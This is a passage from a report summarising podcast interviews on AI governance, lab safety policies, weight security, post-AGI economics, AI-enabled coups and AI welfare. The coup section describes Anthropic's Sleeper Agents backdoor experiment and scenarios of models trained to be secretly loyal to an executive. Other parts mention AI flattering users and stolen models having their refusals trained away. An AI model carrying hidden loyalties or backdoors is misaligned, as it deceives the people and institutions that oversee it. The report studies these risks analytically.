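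Anthropic argues in its defence that if careful companies stop while careless ones go on, the careless ones set the pace. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the promise in 2023. Joseph used a version of it in 2024 to argue against an immediate pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

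The policy achieved some of what Joseph wanted. It pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. His biggest worry was that testers wouldn't try hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for doing so, though it thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

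Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead, or if its competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched. In other cases it would only "strongly consider" a pause. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

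Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic is evidently still willing to slow down, but its leaders have much more say over when and for how long than they had under the 2023 policy.

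### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

Wiblin's remark about OpenAI's board referred to November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. A year later he asked Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, what the nonprofit behind that board controlled (#209). OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money. The charity kept control of the company and capped the investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to the charity.

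By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control of the company and compensate the charity for losing it. Loui explained that a charity can sell what it owns for a fair price, but that control of a company that might build AGI is extremely hard to value. The charity existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and even if it received a fair price, it might be less able to do that with more money but no say over the company.

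Loui came back for several emergency episodes, short, unnumbered interviews that the team released within days of some news. One in March 2025 covered a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge refused to block the conversion immediately but offered an early trial, and seemed sympathetic to some of Musk's complaints. Loui pointed out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object on the public's behalf whether or not Musk had the right to sue. She suspected that the judge was nudging them to act.

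She was right that the attorneys general mattered. In May 2025, after talks with both of them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the final deal followed in October. The nonprofit got about 26% of the company and the power to appoint the company's directors, but gave up its claim to all the profit above the cap.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, went through the terms with Wiblin in November 2025. Directors must put the charity's mission ahead of profit on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. Whitmer thought this was far better than the 2024 plan but still a bad deal compared with what the charity had before. He also noted that the committee had only four part-time members and no permanent staff to oversee a company of OpenAI's size.

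### What should governments do?

Several guests thought governments should control the most advanced AI through the chips that train it. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at GovAI, made this case in June 2023 (#155). Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines needed to make the most advanced ones.

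Heim also explained why this would stop working. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so an ability that takes a huge data centre today may need only a few machines some years later. Controls on chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and he wanted governments to use that time to prepare defences against it.

His colleague Markus Anderljung discussed what the rules should be (#156). He and his co-authors had just proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to regulators, and a means of enforcement, which might include requiring a licence to develop or release such models. Licences can protect big companies from competition, and regulators may not know enough to set good conditions. Anderljung answered that the rules should apply only to the few companies at the frontier, leaving nearly all AI developers alone.

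California came close to passing a law of this kind. In August 2024, Nathan Calvin discussed the bill, SB 1047, which his organisation co-sponsored (#199). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued companies that failed to do so. Calvin argued that the bill mostly held companies to promises they had already made.

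OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Some argued that safety rules should come from the federal government, and that a state law would drive companies out of California. Their most serious argument was that developers can't control what other people do with models that anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could also be dangerous. But the bill excluded smaller models partly to protect small companies, and including them would have increased the opposition.

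A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This gives some legal force to policies like the one Joseph defended, but a company can still weaken its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Two guests worried more about what governments might do with such powers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in July 2024 (#194) for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. These make the world safer without putting anyone in charge, while tight control of AI could help a government or a company seize power. The approach works best against threats like pandemics and hacking, but it is less clear how it would help against an AI that could outwit all the defenders.

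Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years and took the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. But he told Wiblin in December 2025 (#230) that it was too early for most regulation, because rules written now might target the wrong problem and be very hard to undo. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him. However, governments that wait for clear evidence may never get it. Anthropic found the evidence unclear when it tried to measure biological risks.

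### Competition with China

Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher, told Rodriguez in July 2024 (#193) that staying ahead of China wouldn't make the United States safe, although opponents of regulation often argue that rules would let China win. Some dangerous systems, such as tools for designing biological molecules, need far less computing power than the largest language models, so China could build them despite American limits on chip exports. Huang wanted the two countries to cooperate on these risks. China already had extensive rules on AI, though many were meant to control what people could read.

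Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that fired Altman, was less hopeful about cooperation in November 2025 (#227). She said the US and Chinese governments were barely talking and had no shared view of what AGI was or whether it was coming soon. She wasn't even sure that China's leaders had committed to a race for it.

The US and Chinese governments have since started to talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wanted to keep the export controls, and he rejected a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A hotline is useful after an incident, but it does much less than an agreement to slow down would.

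### Protecting the models from theft

Export controls don't achieve much if China, or anyone else, can steal a finished model. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, said in June 2022 (#132) that a company might spend tens of millions of dollars training a model whose weights, the numbers it has learned, fit on an ordinary laptop. To let customers use the model, the company also has to keep the weights on computers connected to the internet.

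Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's filters and train away its refusals. A careful company's other precautions therefore all depend on its security, which is why Karnofsky included security in his playbook.

DasSarma described the problem in general terms. Two years later, Sella Nevo of RAND explained how his team had sorted possible thieves into five groups by skill and resources, and set out the protections a company would need against each (#195). The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

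| Security level | Should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | $1 billion |

Each level includes the protections of the ones below it. Outsiders can use the scale to check a company's claim to have good security by asking which thieves it expects to stop. The scale also makes it clear where security falls short. Anthropic now recommends roughly Level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, but says it can't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies, according to the RAND report.

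### Reviewing the news

In late 2023 the show also began inviting generalists who followed the whole field to review a wide range of recent AI news. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcaster, spent his first episode (#176) on Altman's firing and his own testing of GPT-4 before its release. He had found that the early version would help with almost anything, and took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. In January 2024 (#177) he covered what AI could do in medicine, driving and robotics, and the growing hostility between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed it up.

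Labenz criticised OpenAI but thought the overall situation could hardly have been much better, in part because the people running the top companies took the dangers seriously. That now looks too generous, because OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team within five months of the first interview and Anthropic later gave up its promise to pause. Several of the companies' leaders still talk about the dangers, though, and Amodei is asking for laws to slow his own industry down.

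Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly summaries of AI news, came on in April 2024 (#184). He discussed American and European regulation, which of the AI companies had the best safety plan, and whether it was acceptable to work at any of them. Wiblin also asked whether progress had stalled, since no model was far ahead of GPT-4 a year after its release. Mowshowitz said people were just being impatient. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after the episode.

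## What did guests say about life after AGI and the moral status of AI?

Most of the show's AI guests talked about how to reach AGI safely, but Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, spent about six hours on what might come after it. 80,000 Hours released the interview in two parts in June and July 2024 (#191). Wiblin told listeners in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that nobody had influenced his picture of the future more than Shulman. He was not a neutral interviewer, but he raised many objections.

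### An economy that builds itself

Shulman reasoned from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Wiblin asked listeners to imagine computers doing the work of the most skilled professionals on the same power, and said the electricity would cost less than a cent an hour. That is correct, since 20 watts for an hour is 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.2 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour.

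Electricity would be a small part of the bill, however. Wiblin added that somebody would also have to pay for the chips. Shulman thought Nvidia's H100, which then cost about $30,000, had close to the computing power of a brain but less memory. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about 86 cents an hour, more than 400 times the cost of the brain's electricity. An H100 also draws up to 700 watts, which adds about 7 cents an hour. The total is still under a dollar an hour, before buildings and cooling. This estimate makes a big assumption about software, because nobody in 2024 could get a good engineer's work out of one H100.

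Shulman argued that inexpensive AI would make robots far more useful, because the main thing they lack is a good controller. Today a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of people to work in them. If machines could do every job, including making more machines, growth would depend on how long the whole system took to copy itself. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Shulman thought a machine economy might double in a few months.

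His evidence was how quickly machines can recoup the money or energy put into them. A worker on $100 an hour earns the price of an H100 chip in 300 hours. The best solar panels take less than a year to produce the energy used to make them, or about eight months in a sunny desert, and he expected better technology to bring that down towards one month. Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, so much faster copying is physically possible. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times its original size after a year.

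These are payback times for separate parts, and each part depends on factories and mines that already exist. A new H100, for example, is made in a plant full of machines that took years to build. Shulman allowed for some of this when he said chip prices would have to rise a lot if TSMC had to recover the cost of its factories in one year. But an economy can double only as fast as its slowest essential part, and nobody has measured how fast that part can double.

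Wiblin also suggested that complicated industry might take years to double, since big, complicated animals breed more slowly than small ones. Shulman answered that wild animals spend much of their energy looking for food, and that farm chickens with plenty to eat grow very large in six weeks. He said people reproduce slowly partly because every child has to learn everything from scratch, while a company can copy a trained AI in full.

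Shulman took sunlight as the limit. Capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would give each person about a million watts, enough to run AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, day and night, AI equivalent to 50,000 brains would do about $44 billion of work a year, which he rounded up to more than $50 billion. Nobody would be that rich in the ordinary sense, because legal advice, for example, would be worth very little if everyone had thousands of lawyers. Waste heat would eventually make the planet too hot, so he expected some industry to move into space.

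Shulman thought it more likely than not that a transition like this would at least clearly begin within 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the robot economy with Rodriguez in October 2025 (#225). In *AI 2027*, a similar scenario he and his colleagues had published that April, superintelligent AIs take over car factories in 2028 and are soon making a million robots a month in special zones with few regulations. Shulman's case rests on physical limits and would still hold if the transition came ten years later, while the scenario also depends on AI research speeding up almost immediately. In both, rivalry between the United States and China pushes governments to allow the transition.

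### Why most economists don't believe it

Shulman said the vast majority of economists saw almost no chance of the economy growing 30% a year. Wiblin first asked why decades of better computers hadn't already sped up growth. Shulman replied that computers had been able to do only a narrow range of tasks, and that until recently all the world's chips had far less computing power than all its human brains. Adding ten million H100 chips a year to eight billion brains, he said, doesn't change much.

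The objection he heard most was the Baumol effect. As farming became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food, so further improvements on farms mattered less to the economy. Similarly, if AI makes half of what people buy almost free, growth will depend on the other half.

Shulman thought many economists who said this were picturing an AI that couldn't do management, marketing or manual work, which AGI with good robots could do by definition. He also argued that if 1% of today's work can be done only by people, and that 1% grows to make up 99% of the economy, everything else must by then have become so plentiful that people are already vastly richer. He recommended a review by the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had tried to quantify such objections and found it hard to make them prevent explosive growth.

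The arithmetic is a good answer to anyone who accepts that AI will do nearly everything. It won't persuade an economist who understands the hypothetical but thinks useful robots are 50 years away. Much of the dispute is about when such machines will exist, which economics can't settle.

Some people expect customers to keep paying for humans to do some jobs, such as childcare. Shulman replied that a robot nanny could stay awake all night, know some medicine and never lose its temper. He added that if everyone were about equally rich, parents would have to work roughly an hour for each hour of human care they bought, and few would do that for worse care than a robot could give.

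Time is a harder limit to overcome, because nobody can find out what a drug does over 80 years without waiting, and a vital industrial process might have a slow step that more workers can't speed up. Shulman agreed that this could be a real limit, but he thought laboratories could run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations. He hadn't found a slow step that would stop rapid growth, and he invited listeners to suggest one.

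Another objection was political, since rich countries make it hard to build flats, let alone thousands of power stations. Shulman answered that countries can reject nuclear power and lose only slightly cheaper electricity, but rejecting a robot economy might soon leave them defenceless against a country that accepted it. He added that a small state such as the United Arab Emirates could make a fortune by allowing what others banned. He accepted that people might sensibly prefer the economy to double every year instead of every month, but said this would require an agreement between the great powers.

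One of Shulman's smaller predictions has already come true. TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips made up about 6% of its revenue and would reach the low teens within five years. Shulman thought this forecast was too low, and AI chips reached the mid-teens in 2024. That supports his view that chipmakers had been too cautious about demand, but it is little evidence of whether factories can copy themselves.

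### Would AI advisers make governments wiser?

Much of Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (2024) is about how AI could improve public decisions. Shulman's main example was COVID-19, which he estimated had cost more than $10 trillion. He said a trusted AI could have told governments beforehand that it was worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent a pandemic. It could also have advised officials in Wuhan to report the first cases quickly and given them a justification for doing so, and told Donald Trump that faster vaccine trials would help him get re-elected.

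As that last case shows, the idea requires little goodwill, because the adviser only has to show a selfish leader where good policy serves his own interests. Wiblin pointed out that self-interest can also favor bad policy, since Trump's opponents could have asked how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman thought most people would find that horrible, and that it would badly hurt a party if even 5% of voters used honest AI to work out who was to blame.

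People would then need to know which AI is honest. Shulman suggested training models to make predictions that people can check. This is hard for big events, because history happens only once. A model that learns about the 2008 recession also learns something about that year's unemployment, so researchers can't fairly test whether it can predict unemployment. He hoped that computer scientists on the left and the right would each train a model, look inside it for what it really believed, and get the same answers. The public might trust that agreement, much as people trust geologists of different religions who agree about the age of rocks. But this check, the most important one, isn't possible yet because researchers can't reliably read a model's beliefs.

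People may also prefer AI that flatters them. Shulman noted that plenty of people buy a newspaper that always tells them their side is right, though nobody buys one that advertises itself as propaganda. A dictatorship could train AI advisers to make officials as loyal as possible, until the leaders believed their own propaganda. His best guess was still that AI would greatly improve public reasoning. He gave good reasons why it could, but fewer to think that people would choose honest AI.

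He was more worried about coups. Many coups fail, or never start, because soldiers refuse to take part, and robot soldiers might obey anyone with the right password. He told 80,000 Hours that military AI should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. He wanted large majorities, including opposition parties, to approve the rules the AI follows. Otherwise, whoever was in office when the army became automated could stay in power.

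### Seizing power, and slowly losing it

Tom Davidson, who had explained his model of takeoff to Rodriguez in 2023, returned in April 2025 to talk to Wiblin about coups (#215). By then he worked at Forethought, a research group he was setting up with William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and others. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would do what its operators told it, and asked what they might do with it.

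Davidson described three ways someone could use AI to seize power. They could turn an automated army against the government, or build a new private force with better weapons. An elected leader could also use AI to remove the checks on his power, as leaders in Hungary and Venezuela had done without it. Even dictators have always needed people to collect taxes and carry guns, and those people can turn on them. AI makes all three routes easier because it could replace those people.

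Davidson thought the most dangerous place was inside an AI company. Hundreds of people worked on each new model, and any of them might notice something wrong. But once AIs did the research, one executive could order them to build a model that was secretly loyal to him while seeming to serve everyone. That model could pass the loyalty on to every system it helped build, including military ones. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million brilliant people plotting for him.

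Researchers have shown that a crude version is possible. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and added security flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson thought the models of 2025 were too clumsy to keep a complicated secret for long. But he argued that if an AI could develop a hidden agenda by accident, as Cotra feared, skilled people trying to give it one would be much more likely to succeed.

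His scenario depends on one company getting far ahead of its rivals, and he admitted that the leading companies' models were then quite similar. He expected the gap to grow quickly once one company automated its research. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but they rarely happened in mature democracies, so past coups are only a partial guide to this risk. His remedies are modest compared with the danger. Companies could stop their own staff from using models without safeguards, publish the rules their models follow, and give more people access to the best systems. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, so governments would need similar checks.

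Gradual disempowerment is a different danger because nobody has to plan it. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues named it in a January 2025 paper. They argued that people could lose control of their future even if every AI faithfully served its owner. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper and better. Governments would then depend less on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work, and would have less reason to listen to them. AIs would also produce a growing share of culture and talk to each other as well as to people, so ideas could spread without benefiting any humans.

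Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to run a team at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Economists object that there is always some work worth paying people for. Duvenaud replied that a 12-year-old would work for a dollar an hour and companies still wouldn't want the trouble of hiring one. He thought people living on a state income would have to spend their time campaigning for a bigger share, and that governments would come to see them as a nuisance.

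Shulman had been much more optimistic about this. He argued that if output grew a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the share they do now, everyone would be rich. He didn't think this was in much doubt in democracies. He agreed with Duvenaud about dictatorships, where rulers who no longer need soldiers or taxpayers have little practical reason to treat people decently. They disagree about whether voting rights would last once voters had nothing else to bargain with. No past case settles the question. Oil states come closest, but Norway shares its oil money widely and other governments have stolen theirs.

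The main objection to the paper is that well-aligned AIs would warn their users about this and help them prevent it. Duvenaud called that the biggest reason for hope. But he said warnings don't always help, since many people saw the First World War coming and still failed to stop it. He added that governments might keep the best AI advisers for themselves and forbid everyone else's AI to help organise serious opposition. This second reply is stronger, because it explains why people would lack the protection when they most needed it. It also brings his worry closer to Davidson's. Duvenaud thought people would most likely lose influence slowly, then face a coup they were too weak to resist.

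The interview, 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026) (#234), came out on 27 January 2026, just after the period this report covers. Wiblin apparently recorded it in 2025, since he mentions Davidson's episode as coming from earlier in the year. Davidson's episode on sudden coups came out nine months before Duvenaud's interview about the slow version.

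### Could anyone wrong an AI?

Near the end of part 1, Wiblin asked whether giving everyone thousands of AI workers sounded a little like slavery. Shulman said people should worry about this. At a minimum, he thought, nobody should force AIs to work or create AIs that wished they had never existed. He mentioned a poll in which about 84% of people said AI should be subservient to humanity and about 75% said nobody should torture it.

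Rodriguez began asking guests about digital minds, AI systems that might be conscious or matter morally for their own sake, in March 2023, starting with the philosopher Robert Long (#146). He took leading scientific theories of consciousness and asked whether language models had the features each theory requires. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mind is conscious when its specialised parts share information through a common space. Long thought there was well under a 1% chance that the language models of the time were conscious. In August 2023, he, Patrick Butlin and colleagues used the same method in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, with a list of 14 features. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

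Later in 2023, Rodriguez interviewed Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University (#173). He and Long had argued that people should give some moral weight to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems would probably meet that threshold by 2030. People already take precautions against smaller risks than that. Deciding how much weight to give is harder, because a company may run millions of copies of a model, and even a tiny concern for each could add up to more than the concern owed to all its customers. Shulman saw the same problem, and thought a strict rule against any chance of wrongdoing would end AI research as we know it, because companies constantly start up and delete copies of their models.

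Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to be cautious without banning everything (#196). When there is serious evidence that something might be able to feel, he wanted ordinary citizens to hear from experts and decide which precautions were proportionate. He told Rodriguez that doctors in the 1980s were still operating on newborn babies without anaesthetic, until researchers checked and found that this was indefensible. But behaviour that would be evidence of feeling in a baby or an animal is much weaker evidence in a chatbot, because language models are trained on countless descriptions of feelings, while babies and animals don't learn to imitate the signs of pain from books.

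The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubted that running the right program would be enough to make a computer conscious (#206). He suspected that consciousness depends on being alive and on how the brain keeps the body going. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and he thought a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences. The comparison fails if consciousness is more like arithmetic, because a simulated calculator really does add. Nobody knows whether it is, and Long's method assumes that what a system is made of doesn't matter.

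In August 2025 Rodriguez asked Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic had hired to study whether its models might have welfare, about his team's experiments (#221). In one, the team offered Claude pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose. Claude avoided harmful tasks and tended to prefer helpful ones. In another, two copies of Claude talked to each other with no set topic. They usually came to discuss their own consciousness, then thanked each other at length, using Sanskrit words and emojis, and sometimes ended in near silence. The researchers called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". Fish estimated a roughly 20% chance that current models had some kind of conscious experience.

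These results are strange, but they are weak evidence of feeling. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so Claude would avoid harmful tasks whether or not it minded them. A model with a slight tendency toward warm, philosophical talk will also drift far in that direction when the only other speaker has the same tendency.

A model's statements about itself are even weaker evidence. It has learned from human writing how conscious beings talk, and its developer then trains it to describe itself in a particular way. Shulman compared a chatbot to an actor, whose tears on stage show what the character feels rather than what the actor feels. Denials are equally unreliable, because companies had trained some chatbots to say they had no feelings. When Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, interviewed Claude for Anthropic in 2025, Claude's account of its consciousness changed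 dramatically depending on how the conversation went.

Long was running Eleos by the time he returned to the show in March 2026 (#237). His estimate of well under 1% had been about the models of early 2023, and he had since become more concerned with preparing companies for later ones. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), he, Sebo, Fish, Birch and others argued that conscious AI was a realistic possibility in the near future, and that companies should start testing for it and decide how they would respond. Shulman had wanted the companies to go further and say what evidence would change their minds.
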